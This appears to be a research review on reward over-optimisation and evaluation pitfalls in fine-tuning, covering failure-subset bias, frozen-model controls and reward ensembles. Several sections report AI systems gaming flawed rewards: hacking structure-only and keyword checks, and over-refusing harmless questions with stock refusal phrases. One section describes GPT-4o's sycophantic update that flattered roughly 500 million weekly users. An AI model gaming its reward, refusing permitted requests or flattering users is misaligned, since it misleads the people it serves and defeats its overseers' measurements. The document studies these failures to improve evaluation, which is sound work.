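With a cruder reward that checked only the structure of the answer and favoured refusals, average quality fell at every model size. Even the largest model got worse on 54.9% of questions. In a separate test on reading charts, the reward scored only format and greatly overstated the model's improvement. It rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, equivalent to going from 50% to 55%.

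The questions on which the model got worse depended on what the reward favoured. Under the structure-only reward, training on ambiguous questions, near the border between safe and risky, raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%, which seems to show hard cases getting worse. In a stress test, however, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. With one training algorithm, the 8-billion-parameter model then got worse on 86.1% of harmless questions. The model could handle these questions easily, but a stock refusal, though acceptable for a dangerous question, is useless as an answer to them.

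Adding information to the reward didn't always help. A keyword check for visual evidence raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%, because a model can pass the check by naming objects without inspecting them properly. On the chart task, where a large model checked the evidence, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the checker's reliability. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different tasks.

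All these experiments used reinforcement learning, mostly with hand-written rules as the reward. A preference scorer makes different mistakes, and direct reward fine-tuning may not exploit them in the same way as reinforcement learning.

### Hard cases that got better

Training on a learned reward can also improve hard cases. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter judge that estimates, without seeing the solution, the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on about a thousand labelled answers from other models, so that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

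In the main experiment, accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached with a reward that used the answer key. The gain was 6.9 points on the hardest of five difficulty levels and 2.6 points on the three easiest. The base model already solved 88% of the easier problems, so it had less room to improve on them.

They also counted how many problems changed between solved and unsolved. A problem is solved if the model gets it right at least once in four attempts.

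| Reward used in training | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | 31 | 15 |
| Answer key | 32 | 12 |
| Random numbers | 25 | 22 |

The last row is the most useful because a model can learn nothing useful from a random reward. That model still appeared to solve 25 new problems and lose 22 old ones, mostly through luck and drift. Without this control, the 15 problems lost under the learned judge might look like damage from a flawed reward, and the 31 newly solved ones would look more impressive than they are. The net gains of 16 problems under the learned judge and 3 under the random reward are more informative.

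Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained only on the 1,758 problems that the base model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. This time the judge also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. After 50 training steps, accuracy on the 500 test problems was 74.1%, compared with 72.2% for the base model and 75.3% for the model trained with the answer key. The model trained on the judge's scores beat the base model at every difficulty level, and on the hardest level accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.9%. The test problems were separate from the training problems, so regression to the mean among problems chosen for their low scores can't explain the gain.

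The gain is small and comes from a single training run. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points, and two tests of the same saved model in the main experiment differed by almost a point. The gap to the answer key is within the noise. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts didn't rise (85.0% versus 85.2%), so the model became more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve.

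The judge was worse on hard problems, where it put the average chance of a correct answer at 28% when only 17% were correct. Including partial credit, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. But the judge still distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89, and it accepted only 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training. A flawed reward can therefore improve hard cases as long as it usually ranks better answers higher and the model being trained doesn't learn to exploit its errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor had several advantages, including a judge about 15 times the size of the model it trained, a short run, and problems with definite answers. An image scorer that can't distinguish four cups from five is much less likely to improve hard cases.

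### Over-optimisation on high-scoring prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added 5 million new prompts to a training set of 1 million and found no improvement. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the new answer higher. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the team read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

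They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, a method they call Pre-PPO. For a model with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. With a smaller model, keeping the lowest 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping the lowest 10%. Performance also kept improving past the point where it had levelled off with the original prompts.

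Shen and colleagues describe the low-scoring prompts as harder and less open to reward hacking. The second claim is close to true by construction, because an answer that successfully exploits the scorer gets a high score, which removes its prompt from the low-scoring group. The first claim is reasonable, but the scores support it only indirectly. This scorer compares answers with a reference, so a low score is more informative than one from a scorer with an arbitrary zero point, but it could also reflect an unusually good reference answer.

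The result suggests that over-optimisation can begin on prompts where the model seems to be doing very well. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most. The team didn't track the low-scoring prompts one by one, so we can't tell how many of them improved.

The type of reward also affected how long test scores kept rising. On tasks where a program could check the answer, scores rose throughout training. On tasks where a model compared answers with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where the model had only a reference answer picked by another reward model, scores started to fall after about step 2,100. Stopping training at the same step for all tasks would therefore be too early for some and too late for others.

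### When metrics disagree about which model is best

Case-by-case results still depend on how success is defined. The DiffDock experiment by Brown and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter, although it used no learned reward and so isn't evidence about over-optimisation. In some versions, the extra training concentrated on a subset of the molecule's rotatable bonds. The table shows the starting model and two of the seven trained versions. A pose is correct if it is within 5 ångströms of the true one on average.

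| Model | Denoising loss (lower is better) | Correct poses among all samples | At least one correct in ten | Top-ranked pose correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.603 | 45.8% | 86.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained further on all bonds | 1.655 | 47.1% | 86.9% | 40.1% |
| Trained further on a subset | 1.653 | 47.1% | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The starting model is best at the denoising task it was trained on. The version trained on a subset of bonds is best if a chemist looks at all ten poses, and the version trained on all bonds is best if they use only the top-ranked one. Most of these differences are small. With only 99 protein–molecule pairs, even the 5.7-point gain in top-ranked poses has an interval from −1.7 to 13.5.

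A separate confidence model chooses the top-ranked pose. Its choice from the starting model's ten poses was correct 34.3% of the time, whereas a random choice would have been correct 45.8% of the time. Success on this measure can therefore rise because the confidence model happens to choose better among the generator's new poses.

The results were also mixed for the harder, more flexible molecules. In the 31 cases with six or more rotatable bonds, further training on all bonds produced fewer correct poses and fewer cases with at least one correct pose, but the top-ranked pose was correct more often.

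### A deployed case

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update got through testing.

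OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

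The updated model did well on most offline evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because of the positive results. The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

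The A/B test was a controlled comparison, but it wasn't independent of the new reward, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal used to train the update. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts those ratings. The testers' impressions were vague and came from only a few people, but they were a separate source of evidence.

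One failure of this kind is enough to show that a model can pass offline evaluations and a user trial and still be unfit for release, but not which change was responsible. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings reward and compare the two models on the same conversations. Even then the answer might not be simple, because if several changes together caused the problem, removing any one of them could fix it.

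We also can't learn from this case how often rewards based on user ratings cause trouble. Companies rarely publish long explanations of updates that went well, and OpenAI says the signal is often useful. Its account doesn't count the conversations that got better or worse, so we can't tell whether the update did more harm in difficult conversations, such as those with users in distress, or in ordinary ones.

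## Testing on the cases the base model failed

Developers often test a fine-tuned model on the validation cases that the base model failed, to find out whether fine-tuning fixed them. Two fine-tuned models with the same average on the full validation set can score very differently on this subset if one now solves cases that the base model could never solve and the other has only become more reliable on cases that the base model usually solved. The subset is also small enough for a person to look through.

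The difficulty is that one run is a noisy way to find out which cases a model fails.

### How an unchanged model appears to improve

Suppose the base model always solves 750 of 1,000 cases, never solves 50, and solves the other 200 half the time. It fails about 150 cases on its first run, and these become the failure subset. The developer then reruns the model without changing anything.

| Chance of success in each run | Cases | Failed in the first run | Failed, then solved | Solved, then failed |
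|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 50 |

On the failure subset, the score rises from 0% to 33%, but the model still solves 850 of all 1,000 cases. The rise is regression to the mean, because the subset contains 100 cases that the model failed by chance in the first run, and it has average luck on them in the second.

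A model can also score higher on the failure subset after becoming worse overall. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the success rate on the 200 uncertain cases from 50% to 40% and changes nothing else. The model now solves 830 cases instead of 850, but it solves about 40 of the 150 in the failure subset, so its score there rises from 0% to 27%.

In general, if p is the model's success rate on a case, the case enters the subset with probability 1 − p and the rerun solves it with probability p. The expected score of an unchanged model on the subset is therefore

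false gain = sum of p(1 − p) over all cases / sum of (1 − p) over all cases

Cases with p near one half contribute most to the numerator, and cases that the model always or never solves contribute nothing. The false gain therefore depends on how many borderline cases the validation set contains. No standard correction exists, so the developer has to measure the false gain by running the base model again. In the example, the fair comparison is 27% for the fine-tuned model against 33% for the base model, which correctly shows a loss.

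Rerunning a base image model on the cases it failed requires new starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the old noise reproduces every failure, so the false gain appears to be zero. The fine-tuned model turns the same noise into a different image, so it gets a new chance to succeed that is at least partly independent of the original failure. Scoring both models on noise that wasn't used to choose the subset removes this advantage. Using the same new noise for both usually makes the comparison more precise.

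### Problems missed 1,024 times

Counting a case as failed only if the model fails it several times in a row is a partial remedy, because some false gain remains. In the example, requiring four failures leaves about 63 cases, and one further run of the same model solves 10% of them. If the rerun also gets four tries and needs only one success, the false gain is 19%.

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further. They started with 53,682 school-level maths problems, kept those with whole-number answers that a program could check reliably, and removed any that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 tries. From a random sample of the rest, they kept problems for which at least one of two stronger models reproduced the official answer, since a problem with a wrong official answer looks impossible. They then tested a range of open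 models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, giving each model 1,024 tries at every remaining problem. On 181 of the problems, at least one model failed every try, and on 41 of those, all the base models did.

For each base model, the test set consists of the problems it missed. The expansion rate is the share of these that a trained version solves at least once in 1,024 tries.

| Trained model | Training method | Problems the base model missed | Expansion rate |
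|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron v1 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron v2 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Distillation here means training on reasoning written by a stronger model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at what it could already do. They also note that the two groups differ in base models and training set-ups, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

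The base model can fail a problem 1,024 times by chance and still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 tries, and then a 64% chance of at least one success in the next 1,024. Using more tries selects problems with lower success rates, but it also gives the rerun more chances. If success rates near zero are spread evenly, the model will solve about half of the solvable problems it missed in k tries when it gets another k, whatever k is. Only the problems that the model can't solve at all reduce the false gain.

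Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise anyone using the benchmark to run the base model first and expect a success rate near zero, but they do not report that rate for an unchanged model in their main results. The reinforcement learning gains are between 6 and 21 problems per model, so a few lucky successes would matter. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the distilled models' 66 and 77 problems.

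### False gains from a frozen model

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much luck affects this kind of statistic. They took a copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with no further training and ran it through the same evaluation as their trained models. The evaluation used 128 answers to each of 60 problems from AIME, a US maths competition.

In one comparison, the frozen model missed 25 of the problems in its first 128 tries at each. In its second 128, it solved 7 of those 25, a false expansion rate of 28%. It solved each of the seven exactly once, so requiring two correct answers would reduce the rate to zero in this comparison.

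The remedy failed when the team checked it on more data. Every training run began with an evaluation of the untrained model, which gave them 11 independent evaluations. Treating each as "before" and each of the others as "after" gives 110 comparisons in which the model has not changed.

| Correct answers required, out of 128 | False expansion rate, averaged over 110 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% |
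| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

With a threshold of two correct answers, one model trained on its own answers had an expansion rate of 4.8%. This is below the frozen average of 5.8%, so it is not evidence of a real gain, even though the single frozen comparison gave 0%. A threshold of five nearly removes the false gains on AIME, but the right threshold varies between benchmarks. On a set of easier problems, a threshold of two still left a false rate of 12.8%.

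Calculating the false rate from each problem's observed success rate with the binomial formula gives too low a figure, 4.4% for a threshold of two, because it assumes that a problem with no observed successes has zero chance of success. Measuring the rate instead takes more than a few reruns. Estimates from four of the team's 11 evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used, and nine evaluations were needed to stay within two percentage points of the final figure.

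Verdicts can still vary by chance when the model always chooses its most likely next token. The frozen model's verdicts changed on 15 of 200 problems, with 6 apparent gains and 9 apparent losses. Sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4, so most of the variation came from how the server batched requests. Earlier studies of flips that used this kind of decoding may therefore include some chance flips.

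### A pooled exact test

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem. They pooled the 11 baseline evaluations, which gave 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model, and compared these with the trained model's 128.

The one-sided Fisher exact test asks how often chance alone would put so many of the correct answers in the trained model's share. Suppose the untrained model has no correct answers out of 1,408 and the trained model has two out of 128. If training made no difference, those two correct answers could belong to any of the 1,536 answers. The chance that both fall among the trained model's 128 is

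(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) ≈ 0.7%

For a single correct answer, the chance is 8.3%, which is weak evidence of improvement. Pooling the baseline evaluations makes the test sensitive. With only one baseline evaluation of 128 answers, the trained model would need seven correct answers before the test could detect a gain on such a problem.

Testing 60 problems separately gives many chances for a false alarm, so the team limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false alarms, to 5%. The usual procedure sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/60, where k is its place in the list. That problem and all those before it count as detections. The cut-off is looser for a model that improves on many problems, but a fixed, stricter cut-off led to the same conclusions.

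To check the test, the team treated each baseline evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model. None of the 660 tests produced a detection, but 13 did without the correction for multiple testing.

On 22 of the 60 problems, the untrained model succeeded at most five times in 1,408 tries. Distillation from a stronger model improved results on clearly more of these problems (8 to 11, depending on the training run) than training on the model's own answers did (0 to 2). On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive. Distillation improved results on five in at least one run, and training on the model's own answers improved results on two, one with majority-vote answers and one with answers that matched the answer key.

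These experiments used short LoRA training and no learned reward. They show how to measure gains on failed cases, but not how much direct reward fine-tuning would improve results on those cases.

### New failures lie outside the subset

A failure subset leaves out the problems the base model solved, so it can't show which of them the model fails after training. The AIME results illustrate this. The team had predicted that training on unreliable labels would do more damage. In one set-up, the model trained on its own majority-vote answers to the AIME problems, and at least 70% of those answers were wrong. It still solved every problem it had solved before training, but there were only eight of these.

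To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues built a set of 1,163 borderline problems. They gave the untrained model eight tries at each of 10,999 problems and selected from those it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They then measured its success rate again with 128 new answers per problem and used only these answers as the baseline. Many success rates moved away from the middle, as regression to the mean predicts. This created no false changes, because the comparison with the trained model excluded the eight original tries.

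A problem counted as solved if the base model got it right at least half the time, which was true of 711 of the 1,163 problems. After fine-tuning, a solved problem counted as lost if its success rate was below about 41%, and an unsolved one counted as gained if its rate had reached 59%.

| Model | Gained | Lost | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers that matched the answer key | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
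| Trained on its own majority-vote answers | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| Frozen (median of many comparisons) | 10 | 8 | about the same |

Both trained models improved on average but lost at least 11 times as many problems as the frozen model. More than half of their losses were larger than any change in success rate the frozen model showed. The team chose borderline problems, where the outcome could easily change either way, so the loss rate on a typical test would be lower. For the same reason, the results don't directly measure losses on very hard problems.

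Distillation lost 177 problems, but the team excluded that count. The distilled model had learned to write longer answers, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round of training. The grader marks unfinished answers as wrong. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though these may have come disproportionately from easier problems.

The balance of gains and losses also varied between training runs. On a set of 175 of these problems, majority-vote training gained 20 and lost 11 in one run, but gained 19 and lost 29 in another with a different random seed. A developer who trains only once could conclude that the method helps or that it does harm, depending on the seed.

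### Models that stay close to the base model

Scoring the models on fresh runs removes the false gain, but the subset still favours models that change a lot. Suppose the base model fails the same 150 of 1,000 cases on every run. A cautiously fine-tuned model fixes 10 of them and breaks 10 other cases, while a second model fixes 60 and breaks 60. Both still solve 850 cases, but they score 7% and 40% on the failure subset. A developer who uses the subset to set the strength of a KL penalty will therefore tend to make the penalty too weak.

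The closest experimental evidence comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used 18 language models to filter four language-understanding datasets. For each model, a procedure called AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the examples, removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy ones remain.

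The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored 80–90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter. Some change is expected, because when all the scores are close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. But when the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always dropped, often by several places. The only ones that didn't drop were already near the bottom, and none rose. The filter and the tested model were fine-tuned separately, so sharing a pretrained model was enough to cause the drop.

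A model fine-tuned with a strong penalty for diverging from the base model stays similar to it. A subset built from the base model's failures should therefore disadvantage this model at least as much as a model that shares only a starting point with the base model. This is an inference from Phang and colleagues' results, since they didn't test regularisation.

### Disputed labels and unreliable judges

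Wrong labels make up a much larger share of the failures than of the whole test set. Suppose 30 of 1,000 cases have wrong labels, and the base model is right on 90% of the others. It fails 97 correctly labelled cases and, if it answers the mislabelled ones correctly, is marked wrong on all 30. Wrong labels then make up 24% of the failure subset, compared with 3% of the full set. A fine-tuned model can improve its score on that subset by learning the labellers' mistakes.

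Phang and colleagues found signs of this on the two datasets with five human labels per example. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that remained after filtering. Some of these examples may be mislabelled, and others may be ambiguous or difficult even for people. An image prompt such as "a powerful portrait" could cause the same problem, because reasonable raters would disagree about which images fail.

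*MATH-Beyond*'s answer check helps with wrong labels, but it also removes problems that neither of the stronger models can solve. The grader can introduce errors too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven ways common graders reject correct answers, such as reading only the first boxed number when the model later corrects it.

The selection is even less reliable if a learned reward decides which cases count as failures. PickScore, for example, is near chance on spatial relations, so it would miss many images with objects in the wrong place, and the subset would omit their prompts. Raw scores also have an arbitrary zero point that varies by prompt, so a low score can occur without a bad image, and the subset would include some prompts that don't belong there. If the same scorer is then used to evaluate the fine-tuned model, an image that scores well because of the scorer's flaws will count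 as a repaired failure.

Testing only the lowest-scoring prompts would also miss most of the reward exploitation that Shen and colleagues found, because it was more common at higher scores.

A training signal can even improve as the model fails. In one reinforcement learning run, Xu and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Between two checkpoints, the majority answer's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96% because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

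### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Developers often save a model at many points during training and keep the checkpoint that scores best on the failure subset, which again favours lucky results. In the 1,000-case example, the base model's score on the 150 failures has a standard error of 3.3 points from sampling alone. If a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints with independent samples, the best score will be about 6 points above that checkpoint's true level on average. Choosing the best score over all 1,000 cases would overstate the true level by only about 1.3 points.

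In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on public leaderboards, where the top score is partly due to luck. They repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average.

They also tested a correction that needs no new tasks. It draws many smaller random samples from the existing tasks, finds the winner in each, and measures how far that winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full set. That difference, rescaled for the smaller sample size, estimates how much luck inflates the original winner's score. The correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

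Unlike leaderboard entries, neighbouring checkpoints from one training run behave alike. If the developer tests them on the same starting noise, their scores will share much of the same random error, so the inflation will be smaller. The correction also can't fix other kinds of overfitting. If a developer adjusts the training prompts after looking at the failures, the model may improve on those cases without improving on similar new ones. Testing on cases that influenced none of these decisions avoids both problems.

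### Did motion prediction improve most on the worst cases?

Selection can also mislead when nobody builds a separate subset. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models that predict six possible paths for a road user over the next six seconds, with a probability for each. Its method, TraCS, scores the paths for compliance with traffic rules and shifts probability towards the compliant ones. A small trained network decides when to apply it. TraCS doesn't change the predictor's weights or paths, so the study is useful here for its evaluation, not as evidence about fine-tuning.

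Kohaut and colleagues tested their method on about 25,000 scenarios, and their main error measure fell by only 0.2–0.3%. They sorted the scenarios by the original predictor's error and found that the easier 60–70% barely changed, while the worst tenth improved 9 to 19 times as much as the overall average. They describe the method as a treatment for tail risk.

The evaluation used the same test outcomes to sort the scenarios and to measure the improvement. Those outcomes depend partly on luck, in this case on what the road user happened to do. Suppose drivers at a junction turn half the time, and the predictor always ranks "straight on" first. Scenarios where the driver turned will have large errors and fall into the worst group. A method that switches the top prediction at random will improve that group and worsen the others, even though it uses no knowledge of driving.

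As a control, the team shuffled the compliance scores between scenarios but kept the decisions about when to apply them. Overall error rose for all three predictors, so the small average gain depends on the traffic rules and not on reweighting alone. But they report only the overall mean for this control. Shuffled scores might still improve the worst tenth of cases, so we can't tell how much of the gain on those cases comes from the traffic rules.

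If the worst tenth of cases improved by much more than the whole set, we can use the two averages to calculate the average change for the other nine tenths as a rough check.

| Predictor | Error reduction, all scenarios | Error reduction, worst tenth | Implied reduction, other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 0.0039 | 0.044 | −0.0006 |
| Polaris | 0.0061 | 0.054 | 0.0008 |
| QCNet | 0.0047 | 0.088 | −0.0046 |

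For QCNet, the other scenarios got slightly worse on average. We would expect this if part of the gain in the worst tenth came from regression to the mean, but also if the method really made the worst scenarios much better and the others slightly worse.

The breakdown by type of road user is more convincing, because the type is known before anyone sees the outcome. The error fell by 0.5–2.1% for pedestrians and 0.6–1.7% for buses, compared with 0.1–0.2% for ordinary vehicles. Kohaut and colleagues therefore have good evidence of larger gains on some of the less common road users, and weaker evidence of larger gains on the cases that the predictor got most wrong. Reporting the shuffled control separately for each tenth would help settle whether the gains are larger on those cases.

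### A protocol for failure subsets

A developer can keep the benefits of a failure subset and avoid most of its biases with the following steps.

1. **Seal a final set.** Before training, set aside a random sample of cases that nobody will use to choose prompts, settings or checkpoints.
2. **Select failures with one set of runs.** Run the base model on the remaining validation cases and have people, or a checker that plays no part in training, judge the outputs. Report cases on which the judges disagree separately.
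3. **Add matched successes.** For each failure, choose a case of the same type that the base model got right, such as another prompt about counting or position. These cases can reveal new failures on similar inputs.
4. **Add a random sample.** Draw it from all the validation cases, whatever the base model's result. The failures and matched successes don't occur in their natural proportions, so only this sample gives a fair overall average.
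5. **Score with new runs.** Discard the outputs used for selection. Generate several new outputs per case from both the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the same settings and the same judge.
6. **Run a frozen control.** Put the base model through the whole evaluation again as if it were a new model. One extra evaluation gives a rough idea of the noise in an average, but counts of individual gains and losses may need nine or more.
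7. **Open the sealed set once.** Choose the checkpoint using the other cases. Then run the base model on the sealed set to identify its failures there, and score both models on new runs.

If possible, the developer should also repeat the training with at least three random seeds, as *Phantom Gains* recommends. Counting individual changes takes more cases than comparing averages, because only cases near the borderline are likely to change. *Phantom Gains* estimates that telling two training methods apart takes about 249 changed problems per method, and its pilot with 112 problems produced only 24.

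In the example where fine-tuning lowered the success rate on uncertain cases from 50% to 40%, new runs would give these results on average:

| Cases | Base model, new runs | Fine-tuned model, new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 selected failures | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 850 selected successes | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Random sample | 85.0% | 83.0% |

All three rows now show the decline that appeared as a 27-point gain in the original comparison. With one new output per case, the difference on the failure subset has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the developer could easily miss the decline. With eight, the standard error falls below 2 points.

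## Trials of reward ensembles and other cautious rewards

Testing can reveal the damage a flawed reward has done, and developers can also try to prevent that damage with a more cautious reward, which gives a high score only when there is good reason to trust that score. The most common kind is a reward ensemble, in which several learned rewards score the same output. If one overrates the output by mistake, the others may not.

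### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k learned rewards give an output the scores r₁ to r_k. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine them:

mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised: m − λ × v, where v is the average of (r_i − m)²

Here λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output. In this example, three scorers rate two images and λ is 0.5.

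| Image | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 2.42 |

Image A has the higher mean because of a single score of 6. Both cautious rules give a higher score to image B, which all three scorers rate moderately well.

The cautious rules only make sense if the scorers share a zero point for each prompt, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. If one scorer's zero point is 10 points lower than the others', the lowest score will always come from that scorer, and the ensemble will be no better than a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The fix may work less well for rare types of prompt, which have few training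 pairs.

In direct reward fine-tuning, the choice of rule also changes the slope used to update the generator. The mean averages the scorers' slopes, so errors that differ between scorers partly cancel. The worst-case rule uses only the slope of the scorer that gives the lowest rating. The variance-penalised rule gives scorer i's slope a weight of (1/k) × (1 − 2λ(r_i − m)). For image A, the weights are 1, 0.67 and −0.67, so training would push the third scorer's rating down and the other two up. These effects follow from the formulas. None of the trials described below back-propagated a reward through a generator; they used best-of-n, supervised training or reinforcement learning.

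### Ensembles against a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the three rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the true reward. The main ensemble had five scorers of 44 million parameters each, all trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one condition, the team flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

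With best-of-n and clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) avoided over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single scorer. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and of the three rules only the mean over-optimised.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it until the team added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which barely lowered the gold score. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the gold score substantially.

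The team also measured how much the five scorers disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the model was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the training also penalised disagreement. This suggests that the model trained on the mean was finding answers that only some of the scorers overrated, which is the kind of error an ensemble can catch.

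A developer can't get the same protection by picking the most accurate scorer. In the best-of-n runs, the scorer with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were.

The results are averages over prompts, with one partial exception. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the variance-penalised ensemble achieved a higher gold score than a single scorer on about 58% of prompts and did no better on the rest. The paper doesn't report whether the remaining prompts were hard.

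Random label flips are also a favourable test for an ensemble, because they contain no pattern for all the scorers to learn. Annotators who prefer long answers make consistent errors, which all the scorers could learn.

### Errors that every scorer shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models for a task typically differed by only about a point in accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But on two of the three tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave different answers the highest score more than half the time.

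Ensembles helped more when their scorers were pretrained separately. When best-of-n was used to select summaries of Reddit posts, those chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained scorers had a win rate of 90.0% over the model's ordinary output, compared with 87.3% for five scorers that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single scorer. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, while taking the lowest score worked worse overall.

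Under reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single scorers and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained scorers, though it still occurred with those ensembles. The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Switching to a language model that had not seen those comparisons revealed more over-optimisation.

Some faults appeared in every member of an ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length. After training for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

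Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding about ensembles. An ensemble's members disagree usefully on borderline cases, but far from the training data they often extrapolate in the same way. Optimisation moves the outputs into that region, so agreement between scorers becomes least informative where the developer most needs it.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the optimal solution to the KL-penalised objective. As the number of scorers, k, grows, the model trained on their mean score approaches the model that would result from training on the average score of an unlimited number of such scorers, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. This brings the model closer to the ideal if that average is correct, but if the average is wrong, adding scorers makes the model reproduce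 its errors more closely.

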